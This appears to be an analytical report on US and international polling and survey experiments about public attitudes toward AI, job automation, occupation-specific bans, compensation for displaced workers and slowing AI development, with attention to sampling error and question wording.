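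Polls give conflicting results on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or more. AIPI found the opposite, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those over 65. Fox News also found that older voters were more likely to put public protection before innovation, with 88% doing so compared with 66% of younger voters.

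Different samples may explain part of this. AP-NORC and Annenberg recruit adults at random, while young people who answer AIPI's online surveys for payment may be unusually fond of technology. That cannot explain the Fox News result, because Fox also sampled at random, though only from registered voters. Question wording matters too, since a person can expect AI to do harm without trusting regulation to prevent it. Annenberg's youngest group was 17 points more pessimistic than its oldest but only four points more likely to say the government had done too little.

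Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen especially among adults under 30, and that young adults had become more negative about AI even as they adopted it. A poll from autumn 2026 may therefore find them more worried than one from the spring. The evidence does not clearly show that either the young or the old are the main supporters of slowing AI.

### Whom would people trust to slow it?

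Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Only about half of each party's supporters think their party would handle AI better. 31% of adults approve of how Trump deals with AI, and 67% disapprove.

Many people also distrust those who would have to carry out a slowdown. In the early 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a problem for any plan that starts with those leaders' voluntary promises. Yet in Fox News' May poll, slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI to the technology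 industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%).

People seem more willing to rely on outside experts. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations came ahead of the companies that build it. This may help explain why 86% supported *independent* safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll. It is also an argument for embedded evaluators, provided the public believes they are independent of the companies they work in.

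## Does the public want limits on automation?

Most Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, the AP-NORC poll found, but they are much less sure that it should forbid employers to replace workers with AI. When The Argument, an American online magazine, asked voters about banning automation in particular occupations, no ban had majority support, and more voters opposed than supported most of the bans.

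### Bans, one occupation at a time

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters nationwide between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It asked whether they would support a ban on using AI to replace human workers in various professions. According to The Argument's *Americans want artisanal code*, 44% supported a ban for software engineering and 41% opposed it. Respondents were evenly split on manufacturing, at 44% each. For every other profession, more respondents opposed a ban than supported one, in many cases by ten points or more.

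The lead for a ban in software engineering is too small to show that more voters support it than oppose it. With 3,008 respondents, the sampling error on the gap between the two sides is about 3.3 points, and weighting makes it larger. A ten-point deficit is well outside that range, so voters reject bans in many fields, but a large minority wants them. If 15% of voters were undecided, as they were on software engineering, a ban that lost by 11 points would have 37% in favour and 48% against.

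The Argument had expected voters to protect teachers or truck drivers. It suggests that people support bans in the industries where they have heard most about automation, once manufacturing and now software. It adds that Americans spent the 2010s hearing that anyone could get ahead by learning to code, and that many want to keep that option even if they never used it. Programmers themselves may not want the protection. In a Pew survey the magazine cites, workers in information and technology were among the most likely to say AI would help their job prospects.

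Voters aged 18 to 29 were on average 9.5 points more likely to support a ban than those aged 45 to 64. The Argument attributes this to people early in their careers having more at stake. The gap almost disappeared for software engineering and grew to 20 points for school education, but the education result may have little to do with teachers' jobs. The magazine sometimes shortens the proposed ban on replacing workers with AI to a ban on AI in a profession, and young voters who understood it that way may have been thinking of pupils who cheat with chatbots. The difference also matters for programmers, who could still use AI to write code under a ban on replacing them.

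The differences between professions reflect something real, even if few voters had thought about the question before. If people had answered at random, every profession would have had about the same result. One reader of the article objected that 85% of people could not have a real opinion on such a niche question, and other results from the same poll partly support the objection. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two top issues. The magazine's editor-in-chief, Jerusalem Demsas, also said the public was still forming its views.

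Weak opinions can also change quickly. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares public opinion on AI with public opinion on abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, polls showed that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Mass layoffs in one profession could similarly make a ban on automating that profession far more popular.

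### Which jobs would people give to machines?

For an October 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. They asked whether AI should do the work, not whether the law should forbid it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the paper in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

In the survey described in the seminar slides *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each respondent rated ten random occupations after reading a standard description of each. They first said whether AI with its current abilities should help workers with the job's core tasks, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered the same questions about an imagined AI that outperforms people at the job and costs much less.

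Most respondents supported full automation in 30% of occupations with current AI, and in 58% if AI were better and cheaper, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a university newsletter's copy of an article about the study. Support for AI as an assistant was far higher, at about 94% even with current AI.

Most resistance to automation therefore seems to depend on how well AI works. If respondents meant what they said, public opposition will shrink as models improve and put more workers at risk. But the survey may overstate how easily people change their minds, because those who have just rated today's AI and then read about a superior version may feel that they ought to revise their answer. Friis and Riley also did not ask respondents about their own occupations. Riley expects that people may be less comfortable with automation once it starts and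 they have more to lose.

The percentages count occupations, not workers, so cashiers and clergy each count as one of 940 occupations even though the country has far more cashiers. The 23,570 ratings average about 25 per occupation, which gives the measured support for automating any single job a sampling error of roughly 20 points. A job measured at 55% support could easily have true support below 50%. These errors partly cancel out across the 940 occupations, so the rise from 30% to 58% is much more reliable than the result for any one job.

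### Jobs that are morally off limits

Friis and Riley wanted to separate doubts about AI's performance from the belief that using it in a job is wrong however well it works. They call this belief moral repugnance, a term economists also use for the objection to selling human organs. Respondents rated their agreement with seven statements, including one that machines should never do the job, however good AI gets, and one about feeling betrayed on discovering that AI was doing it. Friis and Riley averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for each occupation, with 4 as the neutral midpoint.

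They classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average, the range that allows for sampling error, lay above 4. If the whole interval lay below 4, they classed it as permissible, and if it included 4, as ambivalent. About 12% of occupations were repugnant by this test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, gives some of the highest and lowest scores:

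| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The 12% is a conservative count because, with so few ratings per job, an occupation that averages slightly above 4 will usually end up in the ambivalent group. Many other jobs were not taboo to automate, but automating them still lacked majority support. SUFE mentions bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators as jobs where better technology alone was not enough to persuade people.

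Moral repugnance cannot easily explain why software engineering came first in The Argument's poll, because other technical desk jobs, such as biostatistics, are among those people find least objectionable to automate. Voters seem to have two separate reasons for wanting limits. They want a human to look after children or hear a confession for the sake of the child or the person confessing, but they may want to protect programmers and factory workers for the workers' own sake. The first reason supports a lasting ban or a staffing mandate, because a parent who wants a human carer gains nothing from a payment to the carer who lost the job. Compensation or a good new job for the displaced worker could satisfy voters whose concern is the workers.

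Rules limiting AI in the occupations where the public finds it repugnant would also help some workers much more than others. These occupations tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of white and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that resistance to AI in these occupations could increase economic and racial inequality, although it may reduce inequality between men and women.

Other research suggests that moral objections are more common. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes researchers who surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that most opponents of AI would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. The surveys covered AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, and people who objected to one on moral grounds tended to object to the others.

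The two results are compatible. Suppose 30% of people oppose AI in a job and two-thirds of them would never change their minds. These firm opponents would be 20% of the public, too few to stop a majority from accepting automation but enough to sustain a campaign against it. The applications also differ, and a romantic companion or an AI artist is more likely to provoke a moral reaction than a filing system.

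### What workers want for their own tasks

People might be more willing to see other people's jobs automated than their own. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers about tasks they perform themselves. Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks. Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. They also considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their job. Then they imagined an AI that could do the task completely and rated how much they wanted it to, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

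The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Workers were not necessarily against automating the rest, because 3 means "moderately" on this scale and 2 means "slightly", so only a 1 is a clear refusal. Just 6% of tasks averaged 2 or less, and 7% averaged 4 or more. Most workers would accept some help with most tasks, without much enthusiasm.

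The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of the favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. Almost half cited repetitive tasks. People can therefore want tasks automated without wanting jobs automated. A clerk who wants AI to process invoices so they can spend more time with customers expects to keep the job, though the employer may prefer to cut posts.

Only 28% of participants expressed worries or negative feelings when they described how they might use AI at work. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, and 23% (about 6% of all participants) feared being replaced. In 45% of occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. Resistance was greater in creative work. Workers in arts, design and media were positive about automating only 17% of tasks, according to TinyFish's summary of the study.

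Shao and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn and the online platforms Prolific and Upwork, and asked only about tasks people can do on a computer. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what drivers, carers or shop assistants think. The survey also predates the much more capable AI agents of 2026. At the time, fewer workers had reason to think AI could do most of their job.

### Why protection is more popular than bans

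General questions about AI and jobs produce much larger majorities than The Argument's bans did. In an early 2026 poll reported in Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence: Key insights, data and tables*, nearly three in four Americans wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities had risen from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

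Working Families Power, a progressive organisation, commissioned a poll of just over 2,500 working-class voters. The least popular policy, taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and using the money to support the unemployed, had 69% support, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Rules to make companies share AI's productivity gains through higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours had 79% support, and free training or education for displaced workers had 84%. The New Republic reports that the pollsters defined "working class" partly by whether people had savings or other security if they lost their job. These respondents therefore had more to fear from unemployment than the average voter.

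People outside the United States also want government action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among respondents who had read no political message about AI, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. When the researchers offered this group three petitions, 17% were willing to sign one that warned about the effects on workers, 16% a balanced one and 12% an optimistic one. The balanced petition called for promoting the technology as well as protecting workers, so some people who want intervention want the government to encourage automation.

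The British public is also worried. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found that in April 2026, 57% of people in the UK expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment, while only 17% expected it to create at least as many as it eliminates. Horton (2026), in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*, reports strong support in the same research for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining. Neither would necessarily stop employers from replacing staff.

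In May 2017, Pew Research Center asked 4,135 US adults to imagine that robots and computers could do many human jobs. By 58% to 41%, they favoured limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. Most (85%) also favoured restricting machines mainly to work that is dangerous or unhealthy for people.

| Policy | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
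| Free training or education for displaced workers | Working Families Power, 2026 | 84% |
| Government action to prevent AI job losses | Ipsos, 2026 | Nearly 75% |
| Tax on large firms that replace workers, to fund support for the unemployed | Working Families Power, 2026 | 69% |
| Limits on the number of jobs businesses can replace with machines | Pew Research Center, 2017 | 58% |
| Ban on replacing software engineers with AI | The Argument, 2026 | 44% |
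| Ban on replacing manufacturing workers with AI | The Argument, 2026 | 44% |

The polls sampled different groups, so small differences between the rows mean little. But support clearly falls as proposals go from helping workers to restricting employers. If the same people had answered every question, about 30% would want the government to prevent job losses but not support even the most popular ban.

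One reason is that "protecting workers" can mean almost anything. People who want unemployment benefits, retraining, a robot tax or an automation ban can all agree with it, and so can people with no policy in mind. A ban is a single policy with visible disadvantages. Someone who dislikes layoffs may also want cheaper software and goods, and may doubt that the government can tell which dismissals were due to AI.

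Another is that people expect AI to harm other workers more than themselves. In Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), a June poll of 1,533 people in the American labour force, 67% said AI would make the worker experience worse. But among those with a job, only 6% thought AI would replace them, while 34% expected it to improve their job and 34% expected no effect. People who don't expect to be replaced still have reason to want a safety net, since they may be wrong, but they have less reason to give up tools they find useful. Personal worry is growing, however: Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

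Ipsos' 67% is hard to interpret because respondents had to choose between two statements, and the pessimistic one mentioned both job losses and greater pressure to increase productivity. Someone who expects more pressure but no layoffs would have chosen it. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% of voters consider it important or essential for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection", but a voter who cares only about children's safety online could agree with that.

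Campaigners sometimes present such answers as support for much stricter policies. The consumer group Public Citizen included the Ipsos result on preventing job losses in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation of dozens of polls. None of the results it lists is about forbidding employers to replace workers.

Pew's 2017 survey and The Argument's poll used different questions, so Pew's 58% does not show that Americans used to be keener on restraint. Pew asked about a "limit" on the number of jobs, which could be a mild quota that slows the largest layoffs, whereas a ban protects every job in a profession. Pew also described a future in which machines had already become widely capable. Almost everyone in its survey chose a side, while 12–15% in The Argument's poll gave no opinion on the two most popular bans. Voters in 2026 might well support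 a limit too, such as one that let a company automate no more than 5% of its jobs a year.

### New jobs before payments

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests campaign messages for Democrats, asked people to choose between ways of helping workers. It surveyed 6,594 Americans from online panels on 11 March 2026. The results appear in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*:

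| Subject | More popular option | Less popular options | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting people from AI job losses | The government ensures that new, good-paying jobs are available: 54% | The government gives people money directly: 17%; it does not intervene: 15% | 14% |
| The government's main priority | Help for displaced workers, even if it limits tech companies' profits: 58% | Incentives for tech companies to keep innovating, even if they profit while eliminating jobs: 20% | 22% |
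| Tech companies' profits from AI | No unlimited profits, and companies pay for the jobs AI eliminates: 55% | As much profit as the free market allows: 24% | 21% |

Trump voters leaned the same way, but less strongly. They preferred new jobs to payments by 51% to 13%, while 22% wanted no intervention. They also favoured making tech companies pay for lost jobs by 46% to 30%.

The wording favours the winning answers. In the first question, one option includes "good-paying jobs", while the other includes only enough money to meet basic needs. Neither includes the cost to taxpayers. In the second, the pro-industry option includes the loss of American jobs, which makes it hard to choose even for people who think innovation will create more jobs than it destroys. The third refers to "unlimited profits", an idea few people like. It also combines a cap on profits with liability for lost jobs, so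 it does not show how many people support either one alone.

Other polls also find a preference for work over payments. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a Blue Rose poll that asked 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Most valued jobs for the dignity and purpose they provide, and more people favored a job guarantee than a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Consistent Democratic voters were more inclined towards the basic income. Fortune (2026) wrote that workers in a Harris poll for the Milken Institute wanted "help navigating the transition, not a check to sit it out". They supported wage insurance, free training at community colleges and advance notice of layoffs. Of these, only the notice period would slow replacement, and only by a few weeks or months.

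Support for direct payments is much higher when a survey doesn't offer an alternative. In Pew's 2017 survey, 60% supported a guaranteed income that would meet everyone's basic needs if machines could do most human jobs, compared with the 17% who chose direct payments over new jobs in 2026. Pew also described a more extreme future. Demsas points out that the answer also depends on the amount, because $15,000 a year and $50,000 a year are very different policies under the same name.

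A guaranteed income also divided the parties more than limits on machines did. In 2017, 77% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans supported a guaranteed income (Axios, *Americans just don't fear robots*, 2017), while majorities in both parties supported restricting machines to dangerous or unhealthy work. The party gap was between those two for a national service programme that would pay people to do tasks even if machines could do them faster or cheaper, which 66% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans supported. Half of Americans thought the government had a duty to look after displaced workers even if that required much higher taxes, and 49% disagreed (Workplace Insight, 2017). The chart titles in Pew Research Center's *More worry than enthusiasm about machines doing many human jobs* (2017) indicate that views on limiting the number of jobs businesses automate differed mainly by education.

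Like an automation tax, a charge for lost jobs slows replacement only if it is high enough. Suppose AI saves an employer $40,000 a year for each job it replaces, and the employer must pay a one-off charge of $60,000 per job. The charge pays for about a year of support for the worker, but the employer recovers it in 18 months and will probably automate anyway. A charge of $400,000 would take ten years to recover and would stop most replacement. Blue Rose's question was about tech companies that profit from AI, not employers that use it. If the tech companies paid the charge and raised their prices only slightly, employers would have little reason to keep their workers.

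Blue Rose did not offer people the option of keeping their current jobs. Its questions offered help only after a worker had lost a job to AI, so the 54% who chose new jobs were not rejecting limits on automation, and some might have preferred a limit if offered one. The Argument asked about bans but not about slower or partial limits. These polls show that voters like compensation and are wary of bans, but not whether they would choose a new job over the right to keep the old one.

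### Keeping a human involved

Staffing mandates may win more public support than bans, because people like having both a human and a machine. In March, Quinnipiac asked adults to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% still wanted to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. Friis and Riley similarly found that nearly everyone accepts AI as an assistant. A union publication, The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, reports that 79% of voters think AI should not be used without meaningful human oversight, though unions have an interest in that result.

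A patient who wants a doctor to check their scan is asking for better care, not for the hospital to keep all its radiologists. If AI makes each check ten times faster, one radiologist can oversee the work that ten used to do, and every patient still gets a human opinion. A staffing mandate protects most of the jobs only if it also sets a minimum number of staff or a maximum number of cases per person. Voters might support such a rule less once they learned it would make their care more expensive.

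## Does fear for jobs create demand for restraint?

Workers who fear for their jobs tend to want more from the government. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked 4,284 members of the American labour force in March and April 2022 how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Those who saw no risk favoured an average income tax rate below 15%, while those who felt certain of losing their job favoured about 33%.

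Fear of automation may not cause the policy preferences that accompany it. Someone who finds it hard to learn new skills might, for that reason, both fear automation and want a generous welfare state. Survey experiments, which can test whether fear is the cause, suggest that stories about automation in general create little demand for restraint, and that a threat to a person's own job creates more.

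Many of these studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations moves someone in the middle past about 6% of the others, and an effect of 0.34 moves them past about 13%.

### Other people's jobs

In August and September 2022, Ladreit gave 2,977 US adults from an online panel a short news story about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workforce (*Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, 2022). One group read a version that gave no cause for the layoffs. A second group read that the company was automating part of its production. A third group read the automation version after learning that the World Bank ranks the US government among the most effective in the world.

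Everyone then rated six policies: retraining, financial help for people who lose their jobs, higher taxes on firms, regulation of how firms operate, tariffs, and immigration restrictions. Ladreit combined these into three pairs. Naming automation as the cause changed support for each pair by less than 0.04 standard deviations, and no change was statistically significant. The message about effective government had no significant effect on support either.

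About three-quarters of the readers who were given no cause for the layoffs already supported retraining and financial help for the workers. Both versions described layoffs, so the experiment measures only how naming automation as the cause changes people's reaction to them.

Only one of Ladreit's questions, adapted from a 2017 Pew question, was about limiting automation. Respondents chose between limiting the number of jobs that firms can replace with machines and agreeing that firms are justified in using better and cheaper robots. Among those who had read no cause, 35.7% sided with the firms. The automation story raised that share by 4.2 points. The true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about eight points, but there is no sign that the story increased demand for limits.

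Ladreit cites a similar experiment by Wu with a different result. In Wu's experiment, reading a story about automation increased demand to restrict companies' use of new technology. The comparison group had not read about any job losses, so part of the effect may be a reaction to the layoffs rather than to automation.

Political warnings have a clearer effect. In their three-country survey, Battiston and colleagues showed most of the 11,418 respondents one of three invented political statements about automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised policies to protect workers. It raised the share of respondents who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% to about 71%. A statement that balanced hopes and fears raised it by 4.0 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

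People who want politicians to intervene don't necessarily want restraint. When respondents chose among specific policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. The regulation category consisted of imposing stronger rules on big technology companies and breaking them up, neither of which would necessarily protect anyone's job. Taxing robots was an exception, because the pessimistic and optimistic statements had clearly different effects on support for it.

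Few people acted on their views. About 43% of respondents said they intended to sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 36% chose the petition that warned about the effects on workers, or about 1% of the whole sample. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign any petition.

Reassuring people does not reliably reduce demand for policy either. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2022), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 workers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. They told some workers that digital technologies need not reduce total employment, citing a study that found no net job losses from robots. Worry about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations, but average demand for policy did not change.

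That average combines opposite reactions. After the reassurance, people who already expected technology to make human work more valuable wanted less intervention, while people with neutral expectations wanted somewhat more. Pessimists worried less about unemployment but did not change their views on policy. Arntz and colleagues suggest that some people may think the effects of automation are too large for any policy to handle, and may see more point in government action if they learn that the problem is smaller.

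### A threat to one's own job

General stories may have little effect because readers don't see themselves in them. Ladreit's automation story made people slightly more negative about technology's effect on American workers, but not about its effect on their own jobs. In Arntz and colleagues' survey, more than half of respondents expected automation to raise unemployment, but only about a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves within five years. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.1. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in several countries, people who work mainly for status were very worried about their own jobs but less worried about society.

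Golin and Rauh tested the effect of a personal threat. They told half of their participants the average risk estimated by people in the same occupation in a 2020 survey, and showed them how it compared with their own guess. An average of 40%, for example, would be bad news for someone who had guessed 10% and good news for someone who had guessed 60%.

Bad news increased support for redistribution. Support rose by 0.12 standard deviations when the figure was up to 50 points higher than the worker's guess, and by 0.34 when it was at least 50 points higher. Workers who received the worst news wanted an average income tax rate four points higher and a universal basic income about twice as large. Good news had no clear effect on these preferences.

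The tax result suggests that fear only partly explains why more fearful workers wanted a higher tax rate. The most fearful workers wanted a rate at least 18 points higher than the least fearful did, but very bad news moved the preferred rate by only four points. The true effect of fear could be larger, because some workers may not have believed the number they saw.

Very bad news also raised workers' stated likelihood of joining a union by 9.3 points, but it did not make them more willing to retrain or change occupation. Unions can negotiate limits on automation, so this is indirect evidence of demand for slowing job replacement. The news had a small and uncertain effect on the tax rate workers wanted for income from robots.

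In a 2019 survey reported in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (2022), Ehret asked 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India which algorithm in each of five pairs the government should prohibit. Ehret varied seven features of the algorithms independently and at random, including the risk to jobs, the use of private data and discrimination. This made it possible to estimate how much each feature mattered by itself, even though a real system that threatens jobs may also discriminate.

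The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people chose to prohibit an algorithm with each feature.

| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment (India: somewhat high) | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Collects private data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
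| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

The threat to jobs affected demand for prohibition in all five countries, whereas the effects of privacy in Chile and of discrimination in China and India were too small to distinguish from chance. In the most severe version of the threat, respondents were told that they and people like them would face a significant risk of unemployment. The prospect of new jobs reduced demand for prohibition by about as much as the threat increased it, although the new jobs would go to society in general rather than to the respondent.

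An algorithm's other merits could also make up for a threat to jobs. In Germany and the UK, people were no more likely than average to prohibit an algorithm that threatened jobs and created none if it respected privacy, treated groups equally and was easy to understand. But benefits to employment did not make up for the worst moral features.

Ehret required respondents to forbid one of two algorithms, so the results don't show how many people want any prohibition at all. The samples were also small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and consisted entirely of online volunteers. Respondents separately rated how much they approved of each algorithm, and these ratings followed a similar pattern. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

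### Slower technology or compensation?

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in Spain on support for slowing new technology at work and for compensation. The survey took place in October and November 2018, according to a conference abstract by Kuo, Gallego and colleagues. Most workers thought the technology had positive effects, and few wanted to slow it. The worried minority did want to slow it, but there was little evidence that they wanted more compensation than other people.

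To test whether worry was the cause, Gallego and colleagues prompted a randomly chosen group to think about technological change in the workplace. They compared this group with people who received no prompt or thought about other problems at work. The results again linked concern about technology to support for slowing it, but not to demand for compensation. Workers may prefer protection to compensation, even when it costs society more, because it lets them keep their jobs, identities and social surroundings.

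Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others with similar results. Workers watched videos of a language model performing the core task they did most often in their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

In *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress?*, Fan, Ning and Jing (2024) ran an experiment in China about factories that install robots. People preferred training programmes to robot taxes, limits on the number of robots and unemployment benefits. This is compatible with the Spanish result, in which few people wanted to slow technology. A worried minority may want restraint while most people want help for workers to adapt.

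Fear can also lead people to demand restrictions on things other than technology, such as immigration. Among those who read a version of Ladreit's story that gave no cause, people who said a robot had once taken their job supported immigration restrictions 0.42 standard deviations more than others did. Among those whose version named automation as the cause, the gap was only 0.16. Ladreit suggests that some displaced workers blame immigrants until they hear the real cause. But both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

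### Do people think automation is unfair?

Ladreit's readers did not think losing a job to a machine was more unfair than losing one for an unknown reason. Ladreit sees this, and the rise in the share who thought firms were justified, as one explanation for why the automation story did not increase demand for policy. The story may also have made the layoffs seem more reasonable by giving the company a motive that readers could understand.

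People's sense of fairness can change. Golin and Rauh mention an experiment by Jeffrey in which emphasizing the unfairness of automation increased support for redistribution. Ladreit gave readers a story without telling them how to judge the company. A union campaign might have more effect if it argued, for instance, that owners were keeping all the gains from work their staff had taught the machines to do.

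Support for protecting jobs also depends on who the workers are. Fan and colleagues found more support for government intervention when robots replaced people in dangerous workplaces than in ordinary ones. They conclude that people support protection only for workers who seem to deserve it, and only if the policy balances technological progress against the risk of unemployment. If they are right, a general rule against automation would win less support than protection for workers who seem deserving.

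### Trying AI for oneself

People can also learn about AI by using it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) describe an experiment from July 2023 in which they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a complicated document. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

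Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid of losing their job to technology or to someone better at using it. Women with ChatGPT were less likely than women without it to expect to lose their job to a more skilled person (7% compared with 13%), while men with it were more likely than men without it to expect this (10% compared with 8%).

Those who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. But they also supported government-funded training more strongly and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think users expected to benefit personally but worried about other people. That would explain why they wanted more help for workers and fewer limits on the technology.

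The participants already had ChatGPT accounts, so they may have been more open to AI than the average person, although only 30% used it at least once a week. The experiment also used AI as an assistant. Anelli's experiment is a better test of how people react to being replaceable, because the workers in it watched AI do their job.

Fear of displacement may also lead to restraint without any new law. In an experiment, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed 2,000 managers in the United States and the UK a video about AI's benefits for productivity, a video about its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated video. The displacement video reduced managers' intention to adopt AI and promote it at work by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a much larger effect than most of those on policy preferences. But it also reduced their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, so slower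 adoption would not necessarily mean more jobs. The study measured managers' intentions, and a company under pressure from competitors may adopt AI whatever its middle managers think.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they presented different threats and measured different policies.

| Experiment | Year of survey | What people saw or did | Effect on support for helping workers | Effect on support for restrictions |
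|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues | 2018 | Thought about technology at work | Little or none | Increase |
| Ehret | 2019 | Read about a risk to their own job | Not the subject | Increase of 7–15 points |
| Golin and Rauh | 2022 | Learned that their own job was at higher risk than they thought | Increase | Small and uncertain (robot tax) |
| Ladreit | 2022 | Read about automation at a food company | None | Decrease of about 4 points |
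| Haslberger and colleagues | 2023 | Used ChatGPT | Increase (training) | Decrease of 7–10 points |
| Battiston and colleagues | 2024 | Read a political warning | Slight increase | Slight increase |

Support for restrictions rose most when people considered a risk to their own job. An accountant who reads a story about a food company can still feel safe, but Ehret's description made the threat to the respondent's own job clear. Ehret's effect may therefore overstate how people would react to real AI systems, because nobody can tell a worker for certain which system will threaten their job.

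The policies a survey asks about also affect its results. Golin and Rauh asked about taxes, benefits and basic income, and the only restrictive policy on their list was a tax on robots' income. Workers who wanted to keep their jobs had few ways to express this. The same problem may explain why some other studies found no effect. Ladreit, as well as Haslberger and colleagues, describes experiments by Zhang in which information about the risk of automation changed people's beliefs but not their policy preferences. According to Ladreit, Zhang measured views on redistribution, immigration and trade, so the results don't rule out a demand for limits on automation.

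Four of the six surveys in the table also took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, at a time when automation usually meant robots and factory machines. Even the users in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment tried a chatbot, not an agent that can work by itself for a day or more. A warning about AI is more believable now, so it might have a larger effect on office workers than it did in 2019 or 2022.

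But a new experiment might also find a smaller effect. Workers in Golin and Rauh's study wanted more redistribution only when they learned that the risk was higher than they had thought. Someone who already expects to lose their job within ten years cannot receive much worse news, so their answers would change little even if fear had already made them a strong supporter of restraint. Researchers would then have to track support over time as well as measure the effect of new information.

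### Automation limits or frontier limits?

None of these experiments made people choose between limits on automation and limits on frontier models. Ehret asked about prohibiting the deployment of particular algorithms, and Haslberger and colleagues asked about limiting the use of "some forms of AI". Neither question was about how fast models improve.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined support for slowing AI development in a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. It related this support to people's trust in AI, companies and government and to the risks they perceived, but did not test whether changing those beliefs would change their support. It studied slowdowns together with bans on certain advanced technologies, not with limits on replacing workers.

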